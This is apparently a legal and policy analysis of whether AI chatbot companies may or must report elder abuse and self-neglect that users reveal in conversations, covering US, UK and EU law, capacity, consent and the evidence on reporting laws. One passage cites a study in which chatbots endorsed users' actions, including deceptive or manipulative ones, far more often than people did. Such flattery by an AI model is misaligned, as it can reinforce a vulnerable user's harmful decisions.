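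The crime exception has no such urgency requirement. It covers contents that the provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime, such as theft by a relative. But the provider may disclose them only to "a law enforcement agency". APS is a social service in most places and probably does not count, so the company could report a stolen pension to the police but not to social workers, who might handle it more gently.

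The word "inadvertently" also makes disclosure harder to justify for companies that look for abuse. An engineer who notices a theft while fixing a fault has found it by accident, but a company that finds elder abuse with a classifier built to detect it has not. A company could argue that its general safety filter was not designed to detect this particular crime. If a court rejected that argument, companies that screen for abuse would have less freedom to report it than companies that come across it by accident.

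| Situation | Report to APS | Report to the police |
|---|---|---|
| The user consents | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent danger to life or of serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Slow neglect by a carer, without consent | Not until the danger is urgent | Only if the company found it inadvertently and it appears criminal |
| Financial exploitation, without consent | Generally no | Only if the company found it inadvertently and it appears criminal |
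| Self-neglect without urgent danger or consent | No | No |

Devices that care services supply are easier to fit within the Act. The user can agree at the start that the device will send alerts to a case manager, and another exception covers disclosures that are a necessary part of providing the service.

### Whether a state duty can override the ban

When a company cannot obey both a federal law and a state law, the federal law prevails. In 2006 a California appeals court refused to enforce subpoenas for stored emails in a civil case because the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil discovery. The Act has no exception for state reporting duties either, so an AI company prosecuted in Texas for failing to report exploitation could argue that federal law prohibited the report. No well-known ruling has addressed that defence.

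Texas could reply that protecting vulnerable people is traditionally a state responsibility, and that courts hesitate to assume Congress meant to displace it. This argument helps when a federal statute is ambiguous, but section 2702 is fairly clear. A better argument is that the Act gives providers a complete defence if they relied in good faith on a "legislative authorization", and a state reporting statute might count as one. A company that reported because Texas required it might then escape liability to the user, even if the federal ban applied.

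A state has more freedom to require disclosure when an exception already permits it, because the company can then obey both laws. In 2018 the Supreme Court of California held that a provider that has the user's consent cannot refuse a valid subpoena merely because the Act says it "may" disclose. A state could rely on similar reasoning to require reports in emergencies.

*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes amending the Act to make clear that key exceptions allow disclosure but do not require it. Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado ran Google's law enforcement and information security team for 13 years. Their proposal mainly concerns government demands for data, but it could also make it harder for states to turn a federal permission to disclose into a duty to report.

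### The dispute over whether the Act covers chatbots

All of this matters only if the law covers chatbot companies, and Colorado Lawyer found no reported decision that directly addresses whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act clearly covers chatbots. She writes that courts have accepted for more than 20 years that messages between a person and a website's server are electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries and entries in online forms as contents, and a prompt is much the same. She adds that a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, but concedes that he may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. Perkins Coie's *Old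 Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of privacy specialists agreed that many chatbots are likely both kinds of service.

In Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026), three Milbank lawyers take the opposite view, writing that consumer chatbots "likely fall outside" the Act. They cite a court order that made OpenAI give copyright plaintiffs millions of anonymised chats, which they think the Act would have prevented if it covered chatbots. The order is indirect evidence of the Act's scope. According to the National Law Review, the judge weighed relevance against privacy and stressed that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

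*Snap v. Superior Court* (2024) is a more serious threat to coverage under the Act. A murder defendant sought messages from Snap and Meta, and the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not cover the companies because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. Many AI companies train their models on consumer chats, so the same reasoning could exclude them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has filed a brief asking the Supreme Court of California to reverse the ruling. In its summary of the brief, EFF argues that people can expect privacy even from a provider that has access to their messages. As of December 2026, no decision from the Supreme Court of California was publicly known.

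The *Snap* reasoning has some support in the statute's text, because part of the ban on disclosure by remote computing services applies only if the provider may not access the contents for other purposes. But the separate ban on disclosure by communication services has no such condition. If coverage depended on how the provider may use the data, two people using the same chatbot would also have different protection when only one had opted out of training. The statute therefore seems somewhat more likely than not to cover saved conversations, at least outside California.

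Even if the Act applies, it lets "an addressee or intended recipient" of a communication consent to its disclosure. In 2011 a federal judge dismissed a claim against Facebook partly because, if the users' messages went to Facebook itself, Facebook could consent to passing them on. An AI company could similarly argue that it is the only recipient of a prompt and can therefore consent to disclosing it. That argument would let the company disclose almost any conversation to anyone, so a court that thought Congress meant to protect chats at all would have reason to reject it.

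A company that uses the Act to resist police demands cannot easily deny that the Act applies when the company wants to report a user. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI's policy is to give American police a user's content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

### When the state compels scanning

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, restricts only the government, so it does not apply when a company chooses on its own to scan conversations. But if a state orders the scanning, the company may become the state's agent, and each scan may become a government search. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1989 to private railways that tested workers for drugs under federal rules.

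In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court applied the principle even to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which is formally a private non-profit. AOL's software had matched an image attached to an email with known child sexual abuse material, and AOL forwarded the email to the centre. An analyst there opened the message and all four attachments, although the software had identified only one. The court held that the centre was a governmental entity or at least a government agent, and that opening the email was a search.

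The court did not decide that AOL was an agent. Appeals courts have generally held that a duty to report known material does not make a provider an agent, because the provider chose to look for it. A state could therefore probably require an AI company to report abuse its reviewers found, but would take a much bigger constitutional risk by ordering it to scan everybody's conversations. Searches usually need a warrant based on probable cause, and a scan of every user has neither. If such a scan found the son's messages in conversation B, a court might exclude them from a criminal trial, although APS could still offer his mother help.

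Under *Ackerman*, if a classifier sends a transcript to APS before any employee has read it, the social worker who opens it may be conducting a search. In 2021 another appeals court held that an investigator had conducted a search by opening images that Google had reported automatically. Some courts disagree when the file exactly matches one that a person has already viewed, but a new conversation about a bank card has no such match. Human review before a report therefore has a legal benefit as well as a practical one.

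These arguments assume that users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats. In May, Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) noted that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether they do. Under the traditional rule, the Fourth Amendment does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a business, such as their bank records. But in June, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location data through a geofence warrant, which seeks data on phones near a crime scene. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this is true even when police get the data "from a third-party tech company".

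The ruling helps chatbot users because their conversations can reveal far more than their movements do. But it leaves their position uncertain, because users choose what to type, whereas a phone records its location automatically.

Objections based on free speech or Section 230, the law that generally shields internet companies from liability for users' posts, are less likely to defeat a reporting duty. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union says in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) that it is unclear whether Section 230 applies to chatbots. Even if it does, a duty to report known abuse does not punish the company for publishing anything. In 2025 a federal appeals court let a claim proceed, despite Section 230, against Twitter for failing to promptly report child abuse material it knew about. A company could object that the state was forcing it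 to speak, but doctors and banks already have to make factual reports. The objection would be stronger against a law that made companies publish opinions about their users.

### UK and EU grounds for sharing

Under UK data protection law, an AI company needs a lawful basis for sharing personal data with a council or the police. It can rely on the need to protect someone's life, or on "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh the purpose of the report against the interests of the people it names. It cannot normally rely on a legal obligation, because English safeguarding law does not require the company to report.

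The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a simpler basis, "recognised legitimate interests", which has been in force since February 2026. These interests include safeguarding vulnerable individuals, responding to emergencies, and detecting or preventing crime. A company that relies on this basis does not have to do the balancing exercise. But the report must still be necessary, which under the regulator's guidance means targeted and proportionate, not merely useful. The company must also explain such uses of data in its privacy information.

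The safeguarding ground uses almost the same three conditions as section 42 of the Care Act, including the need for care and support. It lists neglect and physical, mental or emotional harm, but not financial harm, so a company worried about theft would do better to rely on the crime ground.

Health data needs an extra condition, which matters for the mother's dementia in conversation B and the brain injury in conversation C. Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 has one for safeguarding individuals at risk. Sharing must serve a substantial public interest, and the company must have one of three reasons for not relying on consent:

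- the person cannot give consent
- the company cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it
- asking for consent would prejudice the person's protection

The company must also have a written policy on how it handles such data. This condition fits conversation B well, because the company has no way to contact the mother and her son could answer for her. It fits conversation C if the man cannot make the decision, or perhaps if there is no time to ask him. It fits badly if he understands the risk and has told the chatbot that he wants no help, because the company already has his answer.

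Another condition in the schedule covers protecting the economic well-being of people who are less able to protect it themselves because of illness, injury or disability. A company could rely on it to report that a man with dementia is signing over his savings. A company also needs a condition of this kind to disclose allegations of crime, even when they contain no health data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has similar basic grounds but no list of recognised interests. According to its preamble, telling the authorities about a possible crime in an individual case can be a legitimate interest. For health data, the company usually needs a basis in EU or member state law, so whether it may disclose can differ between Ireland and France. A legal duty to report, such as the one in article 434-3 of the French Penal Code, can be the lawful basis. The duty must come from EU or member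 state law, so a Texas statute does not qualify.

None of these grounds requires a company to disclose a conversation. A company in London that could lawfully tell a council about conversation B does not break any data protection rule if it chooses not to.

### What people expect when they confide

A company can lawfully report a conversation and still betray the person who confided in its chatbot. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that people often tell chatbots what they once told a doctor, a diary or nobody at all, and that companies design the products to invite this. Legally, the conversation is an ordinary record, without the confidentiality of a conversation with a doctor. EFF fears that people would be less willing to seek help from chatbots if their conversations had no privacy protection.

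Voluntary reports can also give the state information it would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain, as Neilson argues in his Epoch Times article on Canada's Bill C-34. Reporting to social workers does not fully avoid this, because Adult Protective Services in California passes suspected crimes on to the police.

The objection extends to people who never used the product. Cheon and colleagues point out that anyone a user writes about also becomes a subject of the information. The nephew in conversation A could face an inquiry because of one sentence that he has never seen and cannot correct. Companion devices can expose even more people. In *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, Akalin and Giaretta (2026) warn that legal pressure to monitor could turn care robots into "potential informants" in the home. Their warning, which they do not present as a forecast, concerns an EU proposal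 on child sexual abuse material. The Council of the EU removed compulsory scanning from that proposal in December 2025.

In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a federal judge held that a defendant's chats with Claude were not confidential enough for attorney-client privilege, reasoning that users have no right to expect secrecy when a company's policies say that it may disclose conversations. This reasoning is a weak answer to the moral objection, because few people read the policies, and a company that encourages intimacy should not rely too heavily on a sentence in its terms. The company could instead warn users plainly when a conversation turns to abuse, before they say more.

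The comparison with doctors and nurses is a better reply. Most American states require health professionals to report elder abuse, and patients still confide in them, so confidentiality can evidently work with a few known exceptions. But a patient gets care from someone who owes her professional duties, while a chatbot user may get only a visit from a stranger in return.

The best reply to the privacy objection is the case of the mother in conversation B, who told the chatbot nothing. Her son's wish for privacy is a poor reason to leave her locked in. The objection is much stronger in conversation A, where the person who confided is also the person the report is supposed to help. A law that treated the two conversations alike would give too little protection to either the mother or the aunt. Sending only the necessary facts, to social workers where possible, would reduce the harm to the people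 named, but the report could still be unwanted.

Some companies may avoid the problem by making conversations unreadable even to themselves. In May 2026, according to Christakis, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside hardware that Meta cannot see into. Such designs make conversations harder to leak or hand over, but they also prevent the company from reporting signs of abuse, such as a locked door. A broad duty to report would give users and companies another reason to prefer them.

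### The bank card in Texas and England

If the woman in conversation A lives in Texas and adds that her savings are disappearing, a reviewer probably has cause to believe that her nephew is exploiting her and must tell the Department of Family and Protective Services.

If the federal Act covers the chatbot, however, the company may not pass on the contents. The woman has not consented, since she asked the chatbot to tell nobody, and she is in no physical danger. Exploiting an elderly person is a felony in Texas, so the company might be able to tell the police, but only if it found the message inadvertently. The state duty is to report to someone other than the police. The reviewer is in an especially awkward position because the Texas duty applies to her personally and the federal ban applies to her employer. She could argue that the ban excuses her too, since she saw the message only as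 part of the provider's work, but the Act does not expressly address employees who report in their own name.

If the Act does not cover the chatbot, the Texas duty applies without this obstacle, even though the woman asked for secrecy. Whether the reviewer risks jail for keeping the secret could therefore depend on whether the Act covers the chatbot, which is unresolved.

In England, nobody at the company has to report the nephew. The woman has not mentioned needing care and support, so the recognised interest in safeguarding probably does not apply. The crime ground might apply if she says he is taking money without permission. But the company would also need a condition for sharing a criminal allegation about him, and would have to explain why it was necessary to overrule a competent adult who could go to her bank or the police herself.

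An American provider would face another difficulty in England. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the Stored Communications Act also protects foreigners' messages, and the Act defines "governmental entity" to include only American federal, state and local bodies. Read literally, its emergency exception would not let the provider send the woman's messages to an English council even if the nephew had threatened to kill her. The provider could ask an American agency to pass on the warning, or ask her whether she would now agree to a call.

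## The adult's right to refuse help

Asking the woman in conversation A whether she would agree to a call leaves the decision with her. A reporting duty usually takes it away, because most such laws apply even when an adult with capacity objects. Critics argue that adults with capacity are entitled to accept risks, including the risk that a relative will rob them, and that reporting against their wishes wrongs them by overriding that choice. Many of the adults these laws cover have capacity, so on this view compulsory reporting wrongs many of the people it is meant to protect.

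The law strongly supports an adult's right to take risks. In 1993 an English judge barred a hospital from amputating the gangrenous foot and lower leg of a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia unless he consented in writing. The man understood that he might die without the operation and preferred to keep his leg. If an adult may refuse an operation that could save his life, an 81-year-old may presumably let her nephew keep her bank card.

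The claim that many of these adults have capacity is also sound. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of Americans aged 50 and over in which about 75% had no cognitive impairment and another 17% had only mild impairment. In about half of the states, reporting laws can cover people solely because of age or age-related difficulties. The share with capacity is probably lower among people who are reported, since abuse appears to be more common among people with dementia, but it is unlikely to be small.

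The woman in conversation A has chosen to let her nephew keep the card and to tell nobody else. A report directly overrides only the second choice, because a social worker cannot take the card back for her if she objects. But secrecy may matter most to her if she thinks that any inquiry would make her lose the only relative who visits. If she turns out to be right, nobody can undo the report. The objection to overriding her choices therefore shows that a report against her wishes needs a good justification, but it doesn't rule one out.

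### Civil rights and disability rights

Nina Kohn, a law professor and the first author of that review, has long argued that reporting laws raise a constitutional problem as well as an ethical one. Most federal appeals courts recognise some right to keep personal information from the government, although the Supreme Court has only assumed that such a right exists. Courts commonly weigh the state's need for the information against its sensitivity, the harm its disclosure could do, and the damage to the relationship in which the person confided. In 2006 a federal appeals court accepted that a Kansas child abuse reporting law affected teenagers' privacy but declined to block it, partly because minors have weaker privacy rights than adults. Kohn reasons that adults must have at least as strong a claim against elder abuse reporting laws.

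In Kohn's view, the state's need to know is greatest when someone is mistreating an adult who lacks the capacity to understand it or seek help. The need is weaker when the victim understands the abuse and does not want a report, and weaker still when an adult with capacity is neglecting only himself. By this ranking, the need is much greater in conversation B than in conversation A, and weakest in conversation C if the man has capacity. Kohn considers Rhode Island's law especially doubtful because it requires everyone to report the mistreatment or self-neglect of anyone aged 60 or over, regardless of capacity.

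No well-known ruling has struck down an elder-abuse reporting law on these grounds, and the state can cite a serious public interest in detecting abuse, so the argument may persuade legislators more than judges. Like the Fourth Amendment, it does not stop an AI company from reporting by choice. But it does show how oddly age thresholds work, since a law like Rhode Island's would require a chatbot company to offer a woman a less private product from her 60th birthday.

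The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, supports a similar objection based on equality. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must provide any support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states should stop letting others decide in a disabled person's "best interests" and should follow the person's will and preferences. A law that compels others to report a disabled adult's troubles but lets most adults keep theirs private is hard to reconcile with that principle.

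However, Article 16 of the same treaty requires states to protect disabled people from exploitation, violence and abuse, and to have laws and policies that ensure cases are identified and investigated. The Convention therefore does not rule out reporting, but it counts against laws that apply because of a diagnosis and ignore what the person wants. Its practical force is limited because the United States has signed but never ratified it, and British courts cannot enforce it directly.

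### How British law treats a refusal

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. Others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to. An unwise decision does not by itself show that they lack capacity. The test in Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* begins with whether the person understands the decision and why they need to make it. They must also be able to weigh the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, and communicate their choice. If they cannot, the Act applies only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of their mind or brain.

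A House of Lords committee found in 2014 that care staff sometimes used the presumption of capacity to justify doing nothing, which left vulnerable people at risk of harm. Staff can presume that a man has capacity and still ask him why he has stopped taking his insulin.

English councils are also expected to ask what outcome the adult wants, an approach known as Making Safeguarding Personal. An older woman whose nephew has taken her bank card might want it back but also want him to keep visiting. If the council only tried to stop the theft, it could protect her money but leave her lonelier. Her wishes guide the inquiry, although it can go ahead without her consent.

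Under section 35 of the *Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007*, a sheriff who knows that an adult has refused a protection order can grant it only if the sheriff reasonably believes that someone has unduly pressured her to refuse, and that no reasonable step she would accept could protect her. One example of undue pressure in the Act is an adult who trusts the person harming her and would consent if she did not trust that person. Even under a valid order, she can still refuse to be interviewed or medically examined.

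According to the code of practice for the *Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007*, the council must prove undue pressure if the adult has capacity. The pressure may come from someone she fears, or from someone who is not harming her, such as a relative who wants to keep the council out of the family's affairs. An officer who carries out the order must apply the same test again, even though a judge has already approved it.

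England has no equivalent statute, but its High Court can protect adults who have capacity and are under coercion. The leading case is *DL v A Local Authority* (2012). UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court's "great safety net"* (2012) describes a man in his fifties who lived with his parents, aged 90 and 85. The court assumed for the appeal that the council's allegations were true, although the son disputed many of them. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012), the council alleged that he was aggressive towards his parents, controlled who could see them, and pressed his father to sign over the house. It also alleged that he pressed both parents to have his mother moved into a care home against her wishes.

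Both parents had capacity when the case began, so the Mental Capacity Act did not apply. The Court of Appeal rejected the son's argument that there was no other power to intervene. It held that the High Court could help people in the parents' position to "regain the very autonomy that the appellant rightly prizes". The power covers adults who are under constraint, coercion or undue influence and, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016) sets out, those who cannot choose freely "for some other reason". The council wanted orders restraining the son, which are easier to reconcile with the parents' freedom than an order telling them where to live.

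In *'Palm Tree Justice'*, Pritchard-Jones worries about the breadth of that last category and argues that judges have since been inconsistent about who counts as vulnerable and what the court may order. She cites a review of the death of a woman known as Miss T. The council's solicitor thought an application to the High Court was inappropriate, but the head of a barristers' chambers had advised that it might be justified. If lawyers who know the case can disagree about this, a content reviewer at a chatbot company has little chance of getting it right.

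None of these rules lets an adult block the first report. British law mostly protects her choice later, when officials consider what to do.

### Whether compulsory reporting deters disclosure

A reporting duty could also defeat its own purpose if people stop confiding in anyone who might have to report them. In spring 2015, the US National Domestic Violence Hotline surveyed people waiting to chat online with an advocate. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) analysed the answers of 2,462 adult survivors.

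| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had at some point not asked someone for help, for fear that the person would have to report it | 35% |
| Had received a warning that the person they asked would have to report | 15.2% |
| Changed what they shared because of the warning | 60.7% of the 341 people warned |
| Had asked for help from someone who then reported what they shared | 8.2% |
| Thought the report made things much worse | 51.2% of those reported |
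| Thought the report made things much better | 1.8% of those reported |

In written answers, people most often said they had avoided relatives, friends and health professionals. About a fifth of the 718 who answered this question had turned to nobody. Among those who described how a warning had changed what they shared, about a third withheld or misrepresented something, and 23% stopped seeking help, either from that person or from anyone. Only 2.5% told everything to trigger a report.

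These results are a serious warning, but they do not measure the effect of reporting laws. The survey had no comparison group in places without such laws, and about 60% of the people invited did not take part. All respondents were still looking for help, so the survey may have missed people whom a report had helped and people who had given up. The question about fear also did not establish whether the person they avoided had a duty to report. Lippy and colleagues describe earlier research as mixed. In one study, few survivors opposed compulsory reporting outright, yet nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known it would report them.

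The survey is also weak evidence about older people. The average respondent was 31, and many feared losing their children or seeing their partner arrested. An 81-year-old is more likely to fear being moved to a nursing home or a quarrel with the relative who does her shopping. These fears could keep her silent too, but the survey cannot show how often.

Studies of elder-abuse reporting have mostly asked doctors. Kohn and colleagues cite a 1989 survey of 336 physicians in which 29% believed that reporting would damage their relationships with patients. In interviews with 20 physicians published in 2006, half had similar worries. These studies recorded what doctors expected, not how patients behaved, and some patients may trust a doctor more for getting them help. A 2012 study of older people who had received APS services found that a substantial proportion would have preferred no investigation.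 But it covered only people whose cases had already reached the agency, so it cannot show how many others kept quiet about abuse.

### What carries over to chatbots

No published study has measured whether a reporting duty would change what people tell a chatbot. The finding about warnings is probably the most relevant, because a company with a legal duty to report would have to decide whether to warn users. A warning may stop some from describing abuse, but without one, users would learn of the duty only when a social worker arrived. The size of the effect in the hotline survey should not be assumed to hold for chatbots, because people have different reasons for approaching a friend, a doctor and a machine.

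The deterrent effect could be larger for chatbots. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which a virtual interviewer asked people screening questions. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves than those who believed they were interacting with a person. The same paper cites a 2025 survey by the charity Mental Health UK, in which 24% of people who used chatbots for their mental health said they did so partly because they were uncomfortable talking to friends or family. If people confide in chatbots partly because no human is listening, a duty to involve a human could remove much of the appeal.

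On the other hand, losing a chatbot as a confidant may matter less than losing a sister or a doctor, because a chatbot cannot visit or notice a bruise. Many users may also never learn of the duty or forget it. Those most determined to keep a secret could switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can read the conversation.

### Replies to the objection

Adults with capacity can usually refuse APS services, so supporters of compulsory reporting can answer that a report leads to an offer of help, not to force. But a report can also have consequences that the adult does not want. In California, APS must report a suspected crime to the police even if the victim objects. Some cases also end in a loss of rights. In Wisconsin's published data, 7% of cases led to a referral for guardianship, in which a court appoints someone else to make decisions for the adult. We cannot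 tell from that figure how many of those adults lacked capacity or had a better alternative, but the possibility of guardianship explains why someone might refuse even to discuss help.

Supporters of reporting have a stronger argument when coercion is possible. A woman whose nephew has told her to keep quiet may send the same message as a woman who values her privacy. Someone has to talk to her alone to tell the difference, and that may never happen unless someone makes a report. Supporters can therefore argue that an inquiry tests whether her choice is free rather than overriding it.

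Taken too far, this argument would make every refusal a reason to intervene. Scottish law avoids this by requiring evidence of pressure beyond the refusal itself. That test applies to protection orders, but it would also be sensible for reports. If the woman in conversation A adds that her nephew reads her messages and that she is afraid of him, her request for secrecy should carry much less weight.

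A third reply is that her consent cannot settle the matter when other people are at risk. If the nephew is a paid carer who holds the bank cards of several clients, she has no right to accept that risk on their behalf. This justifies a report only if something suggests there are other victims. It rarely applies to self-neglect, although a man living among piles of rubbish could start a fire that spreads to his neighbours' homes.

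Wisconsin has built much of this into its law. According to Kohn and colleagues, professionals there must report suspected abuse if the adult has asked them to or if the suspected abuser endangers someone else. Otherwise, they must report only if she faces an imminent risk of serious harm or significant property loss and cannot make an informed judgement about whether to report it. Even then, they need not report if they believe doing so would be against her best interests and record why. Under state guidance, they should consider her wishes and the importance of keeping her trust. The rule respects refusals much better than California's, but it depends on the professional knowing the adult well enough to judge.

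### Judging capacity and pressure from a chat

A chatbot company seldom knows a user that well. Its reviewer would have to judge whether the user was able to make a particular decision at a particular moment, often hours after he made it. She could not take the kinds of practical steps that English law expects before anyone concludes that he cannot decide, such as explaining the risks in simpler terms, trying again when he is less tired or bringing in someone he trusts.

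Fluent writing is also a poor guide to capacity. Some people with frontal lobe damage can describe a danger clearly but fail to act on that knowledge. Clinicians call this the frontal lobe paradox, and it can mislead even an experienced assessor who relies on an interview. A reviewer who sees only text is judging such people on their verbal skill, the ability they are most likely to have kept. The user's best arguments may also have come from the chatbot.

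Pressure is just as difficult to judge. Peart and colleagues point out that coercive control is a pattern of behaviour, such as isolation and intimidation, rather than a single incident. British domestic abuse workers use a checklist to identify high-risk cases, and normally refer one to a meeting of several agencies if at least 14 answers are "yes". A reviewer cannot ask those questions or tell whether the nephew is sitting beside his aunt as she types.

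The chatbot may be a source of pressure too. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. A man who seems determined to stop his treatment may have spent a week reading a chatbot's assurances that his reasoning is sound. The company would then have to judge whether its own product had influenced his decision, and it would have an obvious interest in finding that it had not.

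If the company faced a penalty for failing to report but none for reporting too readily, it would also have an incentive to doubt a user's capacity whenever the case was unclear. The presumption of capacity would then have little effect in practice.

### The bank card and the insulin

In conversation A, the woman's refusal should normally prevail. She has capacity, nothing suggests she is in physical danger, and she has not said money is missing. Under Wisconsin's rule, a nurse who read the conversation would probably not have to report it. In Scotland, even if the woman were frail enough to qualify as an adult at risk, the council would have to look for a step she would accept, such as a replacement card, before seeking an order against her wishes. The chatbot can do something similar by asking what she would like to happen. If her answer shows she is afraid, the company should reconsider.

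The law also presumes that the man in conversation C has capacity, despite his brain injury and the squalor in which he lives. He may refuse insulin if he can weigh the danger against his reasons for stopping, but his injury may prevent him from doing so. His capacity may also change within hours, because severe lack of insulin can cause confusion and eventually coma. A clear explanation he wrote on Monday is therefore poor evidence of his capacity to decide on Tuesday night.

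One possible mistake in his case is much worse than the other. If the company calls for help and he has capacity, he gets an unwanted visit and can send the paramedics away. If it does not call and he lacks capacity, he may die because of a decision he was unable to make. That justifies an emergency call when he appears to be in immediate danger and his capacity is in real doubt, even though he has not asked for one. The call should go to a medical service where possible, because in many American cities a welfare check brings armed police. If a clinician then finds that he has capacity and he still refuses treatment, the company has no good reason to report him again when he next writes that he has not changed his mind.

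## What protective agencies can do with more reports

A call about the man in conversation C helps him only if somebody comes, and a report to a protective agency helps only if the agency responds. Reporting laws are based on the assumption that an agency will protect more people if it hears about more cases. Whether it will depends on what its inquiries achieve and how many more of them its staff can carry out.

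### Reports and inquiries today

The American figures come from the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*, which still had the newest national data in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The English figures come from *Safeguarding adults, England, 2024 to 2025*. The Department of Health and Social Care published data for 2025–26 on 26 November in *Safeguarding adults, England* (2026).

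| | United States, fiscal year 2023 | England, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports or concerns | 1,531,766 | 640,240 |
| Taken further | 885,267 accepted for investigation (57.8%) | 185,270 section 42 inquiries begun |
| People involved | 876,236 | 148,830 |
| Result | At least one allegation substantiated for 303,338 people (34.6%) | Risk reduced or removed in 91.2% of concluded inquiries that identified a risk |

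American reports rose by about 10% in a year, from Congressional Research Service figures of 1.387 million for 2022. English concerns rose by 4%.

England has roughly a sixth as many adults as the United States, so it receives more than twice as many reports per adult, although its safeguarding law doesn't require anyone to make one. The comparison is rough because English councils count concerns about care homes, which many American agencies leave to other regulators, and because English care providers and police routinely refer cases. Still, it shows that a country can generate many reports without threatening to jail people who don't make them.

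In the American cases, self-neglect is more common than all the other harms combined, accounting for 197,956 of the 303,338 people with a substantiated allegation. Financial exploitation is second, with 47,503. The typical confirmed case therefore looks more like conversation C, the man who has stopped taking his insulin, than conversation A, the woman whose nephew keeps her bank card. In England, neglect by others is the most common risk, at 40.8% of those recorded.

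Agencies turn reports away mostly because the adult, the place or the alleged harm falls outside their authority. Some investigate only people the adult knows or trusts, and leave telephone scams by strangers to the police. A chatbot company that passed on every scam its older users mentioned would send many of its reports to the wrong office.

### Why substantiation says little about benefit

The share of reports that agencies substantiate is a poor measure of what reports achieve, because an agency can substantiate a report without helping anybody. In the American data, 45.6% of people with a substantiated allegation received services from APS. Some of the others had refused them. Among everyone investigated, the share was still 38.5%, because most states let workers help a person whose allegation they could not confirm.

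The rate also varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reports. Two-thirds of APS programmes substantiate an allegation when the evidence makes it more likely than not, but six have no defined standard. Kohn and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found large differences among California's 58 counties, all under the same reporting law. Its researchers pointed to inconsistent guidelines, uneven training and differing resources.

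The type of harm matters even more. Investigators substantiate 45.7% of self-neglect allegations, compared with 16.3% for neglect by a caregiver and 15.2% for financial exploitation. Self-neglect is probably easier to confirm because a worker can see an empty fridge or a filthy kitchen. If chatbot companies sent APS thousands of cases like conversation A, its substantiation rate would probably fall even if every report were true.

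England's figure of 91.2% is closer to what a reporter wants to know, but it relies on outcome data from the same councils that carry out the inquiries. It excludes inquiries that identified no risk. It also can't show what would have happened without an inquiry, because some problems end without one, as when a nephew gives back his aunt's card after she asks for it.

### Whether reporting laws make people safer

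Kohn and colleagues searched for studies of compulsory reporting of elder abuse in the United States and found no direct evidence that it makes older people safer or better off. Even the evidence that it produces more reports is mixed.

The best-known study, by Jogerst and colleagues in 2003, compared state laws with the number of cases that agencies handled. Compulsory reporting was associated with more reports and more investigations, but not with a higher share of substantiated cases. Jogerst and colleagues suspected that some of the effect came from the training and publicity that tend to accompany such laws. Daly and colleagues also found more investigations that year, but no significant difference in reports. Forty-four states and the District of Columbia already had a reporting law by then, which left only six states for comparison. A 2018 study of financial exploitation found no significant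 rise in reports after states adopted such laws.

Washington State's reporting law took effect in July 1985, and Fredriksen compared the following six months with the same period a year earlier. The reporting rate almost doubled. Cases that were unsuitable for adult protective services, or in which workers lost contact with the person, rose by 56%, and the share of cases that workers could not substantiate hardly changed. Clients refused services slightly less often. Fredriksen warned that the six months might have captured only an initial burst of reports.

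Kohn and colleagues conclude that the extra reports may tend to lack merit, or that agencies lack the staff to confirm them. But the number of confirmed cases can rise even if the substantiation rate doesn't. If a law raises investigations from 1,000 to 1,500 and workers still substantiate a third, they confirm 500 cases instead of 333. The extra reports are then about as likely to be substantiated as the old ones, and some of the additional people may get help that nobody would otherwise have offered them. The article also cites a child abuse reporting law in Western Australia as evidence of a short-term effect, but reports there tripled in two years and then levelled off, so the increase may have lasted.

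It is harder to say whether APS would help the additional people reported. In a multi-state study of victims who received APS services, which Kohn and colleagues also cite, slightly more than half felt safer afterwards, a respectable result for a service that often reaches families late in their troubles. About 30% did not say they were satisfied. Neither figure has a comparison group.

Some APS cases end in outcomes that older people commonly dread. A study of 211 APS clients in two New Jersey counties found that 74 (35%) moved into a nursing home or other institution after APS intervened. Many may have needed to, because people who come to the attention of APS are often already ill or confused. An earlier study found that referral to APS was the strongest predictor of a move to a nursing home, but this does not show that the referral caused the move.

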